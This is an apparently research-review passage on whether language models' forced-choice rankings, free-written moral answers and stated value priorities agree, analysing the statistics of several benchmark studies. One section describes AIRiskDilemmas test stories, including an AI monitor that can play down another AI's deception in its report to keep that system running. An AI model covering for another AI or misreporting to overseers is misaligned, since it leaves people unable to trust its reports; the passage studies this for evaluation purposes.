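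A simpler method would be to ask a model for the most moral outcome 100 times and have people sort the answers by the authored option they most resemble. If 60 resembled the utilitarian outcome, 30 the care outcome and 10 the deontological one, researchers could compare that order with the model's ranking. STONIC's data don't allow this comparison because it collected only one written answer per situation from each configuration.

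### When a model writes the list itself

A model may also write several outcomes before naming the best one, either because the user asks for a list or because it drafts possibilities while reasoning. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* that a model's later choices are related to how it built such a list. They studied numbers, people's names and fictional cities, not moral outcomes.

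Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a list of 200 city names. Models then compared pairs of these names, showing each pair in both orders and using 50 versions of the question. The list contained runs of names on a common theme, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. With nearly every version of the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured names from some runs, including mythology and ancient cities, and disfavoured names from others, such as medieval trades and chess.

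A name's position in the list also mattered. Gemini models tended to choose names from later runs, but within a run, Gemini 3 Flash chose the earlier name 56% of the time. Elsewhere the paper describes a general preference for names earlier in the list, so the direction of this effect is less certain.

None of this proves that writing the list caused the later choices. Blumer and colleagues shuffled the list and had a model regroup the names, which produced broadly similar themes. Gemini may favor mythological names in general, and might have chosen Atlantis over Checkmate even if a person had written the list. A better test would have two models write separate lists that share some names in different positions, and then compare the shared names.

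For moral outcomes, the themes could matter more than the positions. A model asked for ten responses to the drought might write four about rationing, three about repairs and three about prices. If it then picks a repair plan, its choice depends partly on which themes it happened to include.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A better test of whether a model prefers its own answer would change one feature of that answer at a time. The table shows the results to expect in the drought case if the model had only one reason for choosing its lease-and-repair plan. All comparisons are with the authored care outcome.

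| Version of the plan | If content matters | If the model's own style matters | If detail and reasons matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| Same plan in another model's words, with the same detail | Wins | Loses its advantage | Wins |
| Same plan in the model's own words, as short as the care outcome and without reasons | Wins | Wins | Loses its advantage |
| Original answer, against a care outcome that the model has rewritten with equal detail and reasons | Wins | Loses its advantage | Loses its advantage |

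All three explanations could contribute. Suppose that, over many dilemmas, the original plan won 90% of the time, the version in another model's words won 85%, and the short version won 60%. Detail and reasons would then explain much more of the preference than style. If every version won about 90% of the time, the model would very probably be choosing the plan for its content.

Rewriting a plan can change its meaning, so people should check that each version recommends the same actions. Other models should also be given the same choices. If they too picked the lease-and-repair plan 90% of the time, it might be a better plan than the care outcome, and the result would be weak evidence about the values of the model that wrote it.

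Researchers could also replace the plan with another model's answer to the same dilemma, as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers. If the model preferred the other model's plan to the care outcome as often as it preferred its own, its preference for its own answer would have little to do with having written it. Comparing answers that recommend the same actions as the model's own plan with answers that don't would show how much the model's choice depends on the recommendation.

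The prompts should ask for the "most moral" outcome and then which of two outcomes is "more moral", so that both questions use the same standard. The dilemma should also state what resources the town has, so that a model can't choose the lease-and-repair plan because it relies on extra ones.

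## Written answers and forced choices in other experiments

Several teams have given models the same value conflicts as both open questions and forced choices, though nobody appears to have tested models' own answers by asking for the "most moral" outcome in those words. Agreement between the two formats ranges from weak to fairly strong, and much of that variation comes from what each team counted as a match. Tests that only check which side a written answer takes tend to find more agreement than tests that compare rankings of hundreds of values.

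### Short choices and long arguments

The most direct comparison comes from Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo). They used the 1,360 everyday dilemmas in DailyDilemmas, which STONIC also used. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status.

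In the short format, the model replied only "Action 1" (do it) or "Action 2" (don't). In the long format, it wrote exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The prompt told it to start with arguments for the action it agreed with and to order them by its own value preferences. Neither prompt asks which action is most moral. The long prompt is also unusual for an open question, since people who want advice rarely tell a model to order its arguments by its values.

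Nair and Wang then calculated two profiles of the same 301 values for each model and correlated them. They used a different method for each profile, and the details of those methods affect the result.

**Values from short choices.** DailyDilemmas attaches a list of values to each action. Disclosing the health status is labeled with honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, while keeping quiet is labeled with self, independence and privacy. According to *GYROval* (2026), a cultural values benchmark that reviews earlier datasets, GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas, described how each action could turn out badly, and then extracted the values. The model under test doesn't see these lists.

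If a model chooses disclosure, it's unclear which of the six values mattered. Nair and Wang handled this with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates individual players from the results of team games. Here the values are the players and the actions are the teams. Each value has an estimated strength μ, which starts at 25, and an uncertainty σ, which starts at 8.33. An action's strength is the sum of the strengths of its values, so the probability of choosing action A over action B is

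P(A over B) = Φ((Σμ for A − Σμ for B) / √(Σ(σ² + β²)))

where the sum under the root covers all the values on both sides and β is a constant for random variation. After each choice, the algorithm raises the values on the winning side and lowers those on the losing side. It changes them more when the result was unexpected.

Adding up the values has the awkward effect that the action with more values tends to get a higher predicted chance of winning, as the paper's worked example shows. In the first dilemma, an action with five values beats an action with two. All values start at 25, so the totals are 125 and 50. With TrueSkill's usual β, half of the starting σ, the formula gives the larger side a 99.9% chance of winning, so honesty rises only from 25 to 25.013. In the second dilemma, an action with three values, including honesty, beats an action with four. The formula gives the winner only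 about a 16% chance, so honesty jumps to 29.465.

The jump comes from how many values GPT-4 happened to list for each action. Nair and Wang attribute it to honesty and courage being on the chosen side both times, but integrity, which appears only in the second dilemma, jumps almost exactly as far, to 29.459. Some of this may average out over 1,360 dilemmas, but a value that usually appears in long lists will still gain little from a win.

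**Values from long arguments.** GPT-4o split each long answer into arguments and assigned five of the 301 values to each argument. A value's position is based on where it first appears in an answer. For example, if honesty first appears in the third of ten arguments, its position is 0.3. Nair and Wang averaged each value's positions over the answers that mention it and reversed the sign so that earlier values score higher.

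A value's average includes only the answers that mention it. Suppose a model mentions honesty in 900 answers, usually in the third argument, and patience in just one answer, in the first argument. Patience would then score −0.1 and honesty −0.3, so patience would count as the stronger preference. In the short format, a value's rating is based on every dilemma in which GPT-4 listed it, whether or not the model would have mentioned it unprompted.

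### How weak the agreement was

The correlations between the two profiles were weak at all three lengths, and weakest for base models. They were somewhat stronger for instruction-tuned versions, although those for Mistral and OLMo remained low. Nair and Wang suggest that Mistral's result could be low because it was trained only to imitate good answers, whereas most of the tuned models were trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

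The study compares value profiles, not decisions, so a low correlation doesn't mean that the models often changed sides. A model could support disclosure in both formats and still get a low correlation, because its choice counts toward all six values on the list, while its arguments might begin with public health, which isn't on the list.

Forcing a choice can't be the whole explanation either, because the long answers also disagreed with each other. Profiles from five arguments matched those from 10 or 20 poorly, although only the number in the prompt changed. The profiles from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other, particularly on the everyday dilemmas. Perhaps a model asked for only five arguments uses nearly all of them to support its own side, while one asked for 20 runs out of arguments for that side and turns to the other side's values.

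Long answers varied even when the prompt stayed the same. Nair and Wang sampled ten answers per prompt at a fairly high randomness setting and compared the resulting profiles. Tuned models were more consistent than base models, and OLMo was again inconsistent.

Variation like this limits how well any two formats can agree. To take hypothetical figures, if profiles from two batches of long answers correlate at 0.5 and profiles from two batches of short choices correlate at 0.8, the expected correlation between the formats is at most √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, even if the model's values are identical in both. Short choices probably give more consistent results than long answers. *GYROval* reports that when GPT-4-turbo answered 100 of these dilemmas five times, its choices varied with a standard deviation of about one in 100. A fair test would compare the correlation between formats with the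 maximum that this variation allows, rather than with 1.

The long answers were even less consistent on 63 survey questions about subjects such as crime, automation and health, and tuning didn't reliably make them more consistent. Models may therefore be more consistent on the everyday dilemmas than on other kinds of questions.

Nair and Wang also measured how specific the arguments were, meaning how many layers of supporting detail they had. Arguments for values that a model favoured in its short choices were usually less specific. Qwen2, for example, rated respect at 32.3 and avoiding conflict at 20.3. When it argued for avoiding conflict, it sometimes added detail by raising objections based on respect and trust. A researcher who judged a written answer by how much detail each value gets could therefore conclude that the model favours the value it is arguing against.

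The study appeared in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, still with the same five models. All five are much smaller than current commercial models. Moore's and Mazeika's teams, discussed below, used larger models and found better agreement.

### Replying to a user instead of choosing an action

A weak correlation doesn't show which values a model favors more when it writes freely. Liu and colleagues (2025) identified such values in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. Their system, ConflictScope, generates scenarios in which two values conflict, such as avoiding harm and respecting a user's autonomy. In the closed version, the tested model chooses between fixed options. In the open version, another model plays the user and writes a message that raises the same conflict. The tested model replies in its own words, and the team infers from these replies which values it prioritizes.

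In the open version, models shifted from protective values such as harmlessness towards personal values such as user autonomy. This shift is stronger evidence of a real difference between the formats than a weak correlation would be, because random variation would weaken a correlation but wouldn't push many answers the same way.

However, the open version also changes the model's role. In a conversation, the model is responding to someone's request, which it has been trained to help with, whereas in a multiple-choice question it is outside the situation described. A multiple-choice question that included the user's message and two possible replies would show how much of the shift comes from the user and how much from the freedom to write.

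Choi and colleagues' 2026 study of newer models suggests that the direction may depend on the dilemmas. The models always chose from a list, but the researchers added a compromise and a reframed alternative to the original two options. Here is how the shares of two values in the chosen options changed, in percentage points.

| Who chose | Film dilemmas: protection | Film dilemmas: freedom | AI dilemmas: protection | AI dilemmas: freedom |
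|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.1 | −0.8 | −3.9 | +4.5 |
| GPT-5 | +2.5 | −7.1 | −4.8 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +1.2 | −7.5 | −1.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.5 | −6.1 | −2.6 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.5 | −5.2 | −2.1 | +1.3 |

In the dilemmas about AI systems at work, these models moved away from protection and slightly towards freedom, much as in ConflictScope. In the dilemmas adapted from films, they moved towards protection and away from freedom, and the shift on freedom was far larger than in the AI dilemmas. People's choices in the film dilemmas hardly moved on either value.

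This result is a reason not to assume that models become more permissive whenever they have more freedom to answer. The effect could depend on whether the dilemma involves a user, a workplace rule or a family quarrel. The result isn't a failed replication of ConflictScope, because "freedom" and "user autonomy" are different labels and half of the added options were compromises.

### Free answers with known candidates

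Mazeika and colleagues found closer agreement when they tested whether models' free answers match the utilities fitted to their forced choices. They asked each model open-ended questions, such as which one painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They then checked whether the model's answer had the highest utility among all the possible outcomes, in this case each of the museum's paintings being saved.

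The largest models named the outcome they rated highest more than 60% of the time. This rate rose with a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test (a correlation of 0.87). It was 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the size of the models in the short-choice experiment. The paper's overview says that models "consistently" pick the outcome they rate highest, which is too strong even for the largest ones.

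Still, 60% may be close to the best possible result. Suppose a model's two favourite paintings have mean utilities 0.3 apart, each with a variance of 0.5. By the Thurstonian formula, the model would choose the better one in 62% of direct comparisons. If its free answers came from the same utilities, it would also name that painting at most 62% of the time. The test counts the second-best painting as a miss, however close it was. The number of candidates matters too, since guessing would succeed a third of the time with three paintings and a tenth of the time with ten.

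These results are compatible with the weak correlations between short choices and long arguments. A free answer about the paintings is a single name that the team can look up in a list, so nobody has to decide which values it expresses. The question also allows only one painting to be saved, which rules out the combined plans that models often write in moral dilemmas. An answer that proposed saving all the paintings wouldn't match any single one.

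Choosing a painting is also mostly a matter of taste. The result suggests that a capable model's forced choices can predict what it names in free text when the possible answers are known. No one has tested whether this extends to moral outcomes, but it would be easy to try. In the drought case, a researcher could say that the town can afford only one measure and ask the model to name it, without listing the measures. If the model had earlier compared those measures in pairs, the researcher could check whether it named the winner.

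Mazeika and colleagues also retrained Llama-3.1-8B to make forced choices like those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Afterwards, its free answers matched its highest-utility outcome 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%, so the link between choices and free answers mostly remained. But the training concerned other outcomes and may have barely changed the model's preferences among paintings.

### Taking the same side for different reasons

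An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), also found fairly good agreement between open-ended and multiple-choice answers. It used more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, some controversial (such as euthanasia) and some not (such as national parks). Previous work had found that models often changed position between the two formats. Moore and colleagues tested whether this held for larger models, mainly those with 34 to 70 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o.

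In the closed format, a model answered yes or no to a question such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. In the open format, it wrote arguments about the same question, and Llama 3 classified which answer they favored. Llama 3's classifications agreed well with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus (a median of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The team measured the distance between a model's answers on a scale from 0, for identical answers, to about 0.46, for a complete switch from support to opposition. By this measure, the large models were relatively consistent between the two formats. The questions were about policies or practices. Some were explicitly moral, but none required the models to find the best outcome.

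The study found that Yi, a Chinese model, was 27% more consistent in multiple choice than in open answers, and a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57% more consistent. For Llama 2, the difference was 20% in the other direction. These percentages compare how well a model's answers to related questions agreed within each format, not how often its open answers contradicted its choices. A model could be less consistent in the open format just because the judge had to guess which side a balanced set of arguments favored.

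Reducing each text to "supports" or "opposes" also makes agreement easier to find. One answer might support euthanasia because it relieves suffering, and another because people have a right to decide about their own lives. Moore and colleagues would count these as the same position, which is reasonable if they are studying what a model recommends, but the two answers would look quite different in a value profile.

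Conversely, a model's verdict can change while the values in its reasoning stay much the same. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added morally irrelevant text to personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The added text changed some of the models' verdicts, but the moral foundations in their reasoning typically shifted by less than 2%, and most of those shifts weren't statistically significant. The values may have stayed similar because both sides of a quarrel can appeal to fairness or care.

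### What each experiment held fixed

The studies all compare open and closed answers, but each one changes something else as well.

| Study | The same in both formats | Also changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and Wang | Dilemmas and the list of 301 values | Source of the value labels, method of calculation | Weak correlation |
| Liu and colleagues | The two values in conflict | A user asks for help | Shift towards personal values |
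| Mazeika and colleagues | Possible outcomes | Little besides the form of the reply | Top outcome named over 60% of the time by the largest models |
| Moore and colleagues | Question and possible positions | Request for arguments instead of an answer | Relatively consistent |

Agreement is highest in the last two rows, where the researchers knew the possible answers in advance and only had to match the text to one of them. STONIC falls in between, with a median correlation of 0.50 between choices and written answers. But the models in the last two rows were mostly larger than Nair and Wang's, so the pattern could come from size as well as method. Running all the measures on one current model would separate the effect of method from that of size.

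The method of comparison alone could produce very different results in the drought case. Suppose a model chooses the care outcome over every other option, and then writes its lease-and-repair plan. If a researcher asks whether the town should give priority to people who can't collect water, the plan tends to support that, which matches the choice. If the town can afford only one measure and the model names deliveries to the sick, that matches too. But the arguments for the plan might begin with a fair price for the farm and the council's duty to fix the pipe, and mention compassion only in seventh place. A comparison of value orders would show a mismatch, although the model had recommended helping the same people each time.

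## Stated value priorities and choices in dilemmas

Other experiments compare the value priorities a model states in the abstract with its choices in particular cases. Researchers call the first stated preferences and the second revealed preferences, terms borrowed from economics. In most of these studies, "revealed" means only that the model picked an option in a written story.

### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

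*Mind the Gap* and other later studies build on a comparison in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That paper introduced LitmusValues, a method for ranking 16 values, and AIRiskDilemmas, the set of 3,000 stories that STONIC later reused. The values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their own models. Some are moral values, such as truthfulness, care and justice, while others, such as communication and adaptability, are closer to working habits.

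The team started with 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI risk, such as whether a model would lie to stop another AI from being shut off. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each question into ten short stories, then sampled 3,000 of them. In one, an AI monitors a second AI that provides healthcare to vulnerable people and may be deceiving its users. The first AI can play down the risk in its report and keep the service running, or report accurately and probably cause a shutdown. The model under test replies only "Action 1" or "Action 2". In the prompt, the team describes the story as a moral dilemma but doesn't ask which action is most moral.

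Claude 3.5 Sonnet also named the values behind each action. In this dilemma, it linked playing down the risk to care and protection, and accurate reporting to protection, professionalism and truthfulness. If the tested model chooses accurate reporting, that counts as a win for truthfulness and professionalism over care. Protection is on both sides, so the choice gives no information about its rank. The team converted the wins and losses from all the dilemmas into Elo ratings, then used these to rank the values from 1 to 16.

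For the stated ranking, the team asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions without any story. The questions covered every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, such as which of the two is "more important to uphold", and the models had to name one value. Four wordings are about importance, precedence or leanings, but the fifth is about which value the model acts on "in practice", so it requires the model to predict its own behaviour.

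| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated and revealed rankings | −0.115 | −0.318 |
| The same, with each value defined in the question | −0.118 | −0.279 |
| Consistency of stated rankings across five wordings | 0.629 | 0.550 |
| Consistency of revealed rankings across five contexts | 0.692 | 0.762 |

The negative correlations are only weak evidence that the models choose the opposite of what they state. With 16 values, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least as far from zero as Claude's −0.318 nearly a quarter of the time. It is safer to conclude that the stated rankings did not predict the choices.

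Privacy had a large effect on both correlations. Both models ranked it 14th in their stated priorities and first in the priorities revealed by their choices, a difference of 13 places. In Spearman's formula, this difference lowers ρ by 6 × 13² / 4,080, or about 0.25. Without it, the correlation would be roughly 0.13 for GPT-4o and −0.07 for Claude. Because these values are still very low, privacy explains why the correlations are negative better than it explains why the stated and revealed rankings don't agree.

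The last two rows of the table use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Chiu and colleagues conclude that choices are the more reliable measure. However, they varied the wording for one measure and the setting of the stories (such as healthcare or education) for the other, so the two rows aren't directly comparable.

### What the choices measure

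A consistent ranking may also reflect a general avoidance of risky actions rather than 16 separate priorities. The stories were developed from questions about risky behaviour, and some values tend to go with the risky action. Power-seeking was 2.9 times as likely when creativity was among the values behind an action, and about a fifth as likely when truthfulness was. A model that refuses to seek power in every story will therefore rank creativity lower, whatever it would say about creativity in general. This would happen in both healthcare and education, which would raise alpha.

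Privacy's first place could have a similar cause. Violating someone's privacy is one of the seven risky behaviours in the stories, so a cautious model would often choose the action that supports privacy. Chiu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which could also be true. They suggest that developers emphasise data protection, partly because many countries have laws about it.

The abstract questions also don't specify whose privacy is at stake. Across ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher when the affected party was human than when it was another AI. A model asked to compare "privacy" with "care" has to assume some typical case, which may be nothing like the cases in the stories.

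*Stated values, revealed habits*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when a model can easily recognise an ethical set-up, its answer is closer to a stated preference than a revealed one. In the essay's example, a traveller asks whether to book an elephant trek or visit an elephant sanctuary, and DeepSeek v3 immediately identifies this as an ethical choice in its reasoning. The ethical set-up is even easier to recognise in AIRiskDilemmas, because the prompt explicitly presents each case as a moral dilemma. On this view, Chiu and colleagues compared two kinds of self-report, one about values in general and one about specific cases.

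Some evidence links the choices to behaviour elsewhere. Chiu and colleagues compared the value ratings of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests. Models that rated privacy highly tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), and models that rated care highly tended to be less safe (−0.48). But many of the 28 models belong to the same families. The team also had stated rankings for only two models, so it couldn't test whether stated values would have predicted HarmBench scores just as well.

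### Letting models answer "it depends"

Lydia Nottingham, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, complained, among other things, that the original comparison used only two models. *Mind the Gap* extended the comparison to 24 models and allowed neutral replies. The result depended greatly on where the team allowed these replies.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
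| Model must choose | Model must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Model must choose | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Neutral replies allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rankings leave out the neutral replies, which were very common, and this can raise the correlation. Suppose a model firmly puts truthfulness above five other values but has no preference between truthfulness and the remaining ten. In each wording, truthfulness appears in 30 questions, because it is paired with 15 values in two orders. The model picks it in all ten questions about the five lesser values. When the model is forced to choose in the other 20, small details such as the order of the two words decide the answer. If truthfulness happens to win six of those, it wins 16 out of 30 overall, or 53%,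 which puts it somewhere in the middle of the ranking. When the model may answer "it depends", those 20 questions are left out and truthfulness wins ten out of ten. If it also ranks near the top in the dilemmas, the two rankings now agree better, although the model's view of truthfulness hasn't changed.

So part of the original mismatch probably came from forcing models to express priorities they didn't have. But the remaining questions are the ones the model found easiest to answer, not a random sample. The correlation of 0.7 describes how well those firm priorities match the model's choices. It doesn't show that the model has a full ranking of 16 values that guides its choices.

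The remaining sample can also be very small. If a model gives neutral replies to 95% of 1,200 questions, 60 answers are left. Each answer involves two values, so a value appears in seven or eight answers on average. A value that wins its only remaining comparison has a perfect record and ranks above one that wins 19 out of 20.

Even a correlation of 0.7 allows a lot of disagreement. If both rankings put the same eight values in the top half but the order within each half is random, the expected squared rank differences add up to 168, which gives ρ = 1 − 6 × 168 / 4,080, or about 0.75. A model could therefore reach Llama's figure just by placing values like truthfulness above values like creativity in both tests. That consistency is real, but it wouldn't show how the model would decide between truthfulness and care.

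The questions' wording may also have contributed to the improvement. The questions with neutral replies ask which of two conflicting values should take priority, but most of Chiu and colleagues' questions don't mention a conflict. If the forced-choice baseline kept the original questions, the improvement reflects both the neutral replies and the new wording.

Allowing neutral replies in the dilemmas had the opposite effect because it left fewer choices from which to build the dilemma ranking. Mistral-3-8B models gave neutral replies to nearly every dilemma, and Gemma-3-4B called the two actions equal about 70% of the time. The few remaining choices produced an unstable ranking, which correlates poorly with any other ranking. The dilemmas that still got a definite answer may also have been unusual, such as cases with an obvious safety violation, which could push a correlation below zero. The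 Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly kept choosing one of the two actions.

A correlation near zero here often means that the model declined to rank the values in either test, so it doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values. "It depends" is harder to interpret in a dilemma than in an abstract question. In the abstract, it is arguably the best answer, since no sensible person puts privacy above care in every situation. In a dilemma, it could mean that the three-sentence story left out something important, or that the model is avoiding a commitment it would have to make if it were filing the healthcare report.

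The second row of the table is the most useful for predicting what a model will pick when it has to choose. Under that row's protocol, more capable models also showed better agreement (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). The third row is better evidence on whether a model has a ranking at all.

### Giving a model its own ranking

If models fail to apply their stated values because nothing reminds them of those values, a reminder should help. *Mind the Gap* tested this by adding each model's stated ranking, with definitions of the values, to its instructions. The instructions told the model to find the highest-ranked value on each side of a dilemma and choose the action supported by the higher one.

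This did not reliably help. A few small models improved, including Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but many models got worse, and the Claude models consistently did. Liu and colleagues had more success with ConflictScope, where putting value orderings in the instructions improved agreement with a target ranking by 14%. They used shorter lists of values, and *Mind the Gap* notes that their gains fell from about 23% with three values to about 4% with six.

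The rule may be part of the problem. In the healthcare story, protection supports both actions, so the rule produces a tie if protection is the highest-ranked value involved. The model also isn't shown which values Claude 3.5 Sonnet attached to each action, so it could apply the rule correctly to a different list of values and still lose points.

The instructions also gave the model a stricter ranking than it had stated. A model that answered "it depends" to most of the questions received a list of 16 values in strict order, based only on the minority of questions where it had chosen a value. Poor results with that list are therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its own values.

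### General principles and particular choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in particular cases. They asked 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness and other subjects, each in 11 wordings, and followed each question with several concrete cases meant to test the same principle. If a model supports pay based on contribution in nine of 11 wordings (82%) but picks the matching option in five of ten cases (50%), its deviation is the difference, 0.32. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from this analysis because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts asked it to choose.

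On the four moral questions, the average deviation was 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. One question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. GPT-4.1 answered yes, and it also chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. When swerving would hit two people instead of one, it chose not to swerve, which Gu and colleagues counted as a deviation from its utilitarian principle.

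A strict utilitarian would swerve in both cases. But GPT-4.1 had agreed only that sacrificing one person for five is acceptable, which doesn't commit it to sacrificing two, or even to making every acceptable sacrifice. The result still shows that a "yes" to the general question is poor evidence of utilitarianism. Anyone who infers a model's moral framework from one abstract answer risks mislabeling it.

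Nottingham objects to some of the other prompts. One general question is whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner. The model then has to choose between two dates as "Peter" or "Kate". GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking date as Peter and the higher earner as Kate. This may well reveal a gender stereotype, and GPT-4.1's explanation of Kate's choice didn't mention gender. But the model's answer to the general question was a belief about human behaviour, so the choice can't contradict a stated value.

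Another pair of prompts asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then has the model fill in "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. Nottingham considers it unfair to call such a forced choice gender bias. That seems right for any single answer, since the model has to choose one of the two pronouns. The objection would be weaker if a model wrote "she" for nearly every nurse and "he" for nearly every engineer.

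Gu and colleagues also report a second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, on which GPT-4.1 scored much higher than Gemini (0.70 against 0.42). They take this as a sign of deeper changes in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But both measures use only the models' answers, and the divergence grows quickly when a model's answers to the general questions are nearly unanimous. By their formula, a drop from 100% to 50% gives about 1.2, while an equally large drop from 82% to 32% gives about 0.26. GPT-4.1 may have scored higher simply because it answered the general questions more uniformly.

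### Questionnaires, people and newer models

Unlike the studies above, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people, using Schwartz's ten values. Ten models and 47 Americans filled in a standard questionnaire about how much they resembled the people in short descriptions. They also chose among four actions in situations taken from Reddit, with each action representing a different value. Questionnaire answers and choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values, that difference is too small to mean much, so a weak link between stated values and choices is not unique to language models.

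The models' choices were nearly uniform, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair of models. The models' average and the people's average also correlated at 0.99 or higher. Individual people differed widely, so the options didn't determine anyone's choice, but the near-identical averages suggest that some values had better options. If the hedonistic action is usually bad advice, hedonism will score low for everyone, and the resulting value profile will partly reflect the quality of the advice.

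Two other studies from 2026 come closer to testing written answers. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same kind of questionnaire and then 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The table shows how far some values moved, relative to the others, between the questionnaire and the conflicts.

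| Value | Average change | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from abstract ideals to practical priorities. Universalism and benevolence fit that description, because a model dealing with a particular family or company has specific people to care about. Tradition and conformity fit less well, because they are neighbours in Schwartz's circle and should usually move together, but here moved in opposite directions. Perhaps the models rated tradition low in the questionnaire because they have no religion or customs of their own, and then respected other people's traditions in the conflicts.

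*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values models stated with dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue consistently failed to match the stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly before writing. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved the match more reliably than intervening in the reasoning did.

### From abstract priorities to a written outcome

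A model's written "most moral" outcome is also a statement, but about a specific case. The model can take into account that the pipe leaks and that infants are thirsty, facts it doesn't have when asked to rank equal treatment and care in the abstract. A correlation of −0.3 between abstract priorities and choices is therefore no reason to expect a similar mismatch between the outcome a model writes and the one it ranks first in the same case.

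Models' statements about a single case can still be unreliable, particularly when they give reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as drugs described by efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them, and name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, and these weights predicted 80% of its new choices. The attribute a model named was the most influential one, according to these weights, 61% of the time.

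That is better than guessing, but by less than it sounds. Every option was worse than its rival on at least one of the four attributes, so at most three could favour the chosen one, and a model that named one of those at random would usually be right at least a third of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on public policy. However, the models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, and some mismatches must come from errors in the estimated weights.

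This is another reason to label the plan in a written outcome separately from its justification. If a model justifies the lease-and-repair plan by appealing to equal treatment, its choices in similar cases might still depend more on the number of people helped.

A forced ranking rules out neutral replies, but a written answer can treat two outcomes as equally good or state a condition, such as serving the sick first only if the ration can't cover everyone. Some disagreement between the two formats could come from ties and conditions that the ranking doesn't allow. Researchers could check by allowing ties in the ranking and seeing whether a model ties the same outcomes that its written answer combines.

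AIRiskDilemmas would be a good dataset for comparing models' choices, written answers and stated priorities. Chetvergov and colleagues already have choices and written answers for its 3,000 stories, but they labelled both with Schwartz's values. Relabelling them with the 16 LitmusValues and asking the same models the abstract questions would show whether the written answers match the choices or the stated priorities more closely.

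## How much each measure changes when the question is repeated or reworded

If a model ranks five outcomes differently each time someone asks, its ranking can't closely match its written answers or anything else. Charles Spearman, the psychologist after whom the rank correlation is named, worked out in 1904 how much unreliable measures lower a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

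A measure's reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly its correlation with a second, equivalent measurement of the same thing. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and it is only approximate for rank correlations.

The median correlation between choices and written answers in STONIC was 0.50, which could mean close agreement or a substantial mismatch, depending on how reliable the two measures are. Suppose a model's choices have a reliability of 0.9 and the value profile of its written answers has a reliability of 0.4. The two would then correlate at only 0.6 (the square root of 0.9 × 0.4) even if they reflected the same values, so the true correlation would be 0.50 / 0.6, or 0.83. If the written answers also had a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation would be 0.56.

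Measured reliability also depends on whether the prompt is repeated or reworded. Answers to a repeated prompt differ only through random variation, while answers to a reworded prompt can also differ because of the wording. Since a ranking and a written answer come from different prompts, reliability across wordings is the better guide to how well they could agree.

Errors can also raise the correlation between two measures if both measures share them. For example, if the ranking and scoring prompts list the outcomes in the same order, a bias towards the first outcome would make the ranks and scores agree more than they otherwise would.

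### Repeating the same prompt

O’Doherty and colleagues ran their ranking and scoring script ten times per model and measured the consistency of the scores with Cronbach's alpha:

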